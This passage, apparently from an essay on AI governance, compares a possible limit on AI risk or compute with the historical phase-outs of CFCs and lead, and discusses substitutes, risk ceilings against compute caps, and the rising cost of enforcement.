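| The last units are worth little | True for most users by the end | The most capable models are often the most valuable |

The lack of a substitute may be the easiest of these problems to solve, because a limit can lead companies to develop one, as it did with CFCs. The AI Futures Project expects a risk ceiling to work similarly. Companies might agree to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, to lower their assessed risk. A compute cap would discourage such designs, because they need more computing power for the same result.

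The value of the last units to be cut is a harder problem for a limit on AI. Demand for CFCs and lead shrank as users switched to substitutes, so each further cut met less resistance. A limit on AI would apply to models that nobody has built yet, and a company that broke it might gain an advantage over all those that obeyed. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also make those models easier to build each year, so enforcement would have to grow stronger over time.
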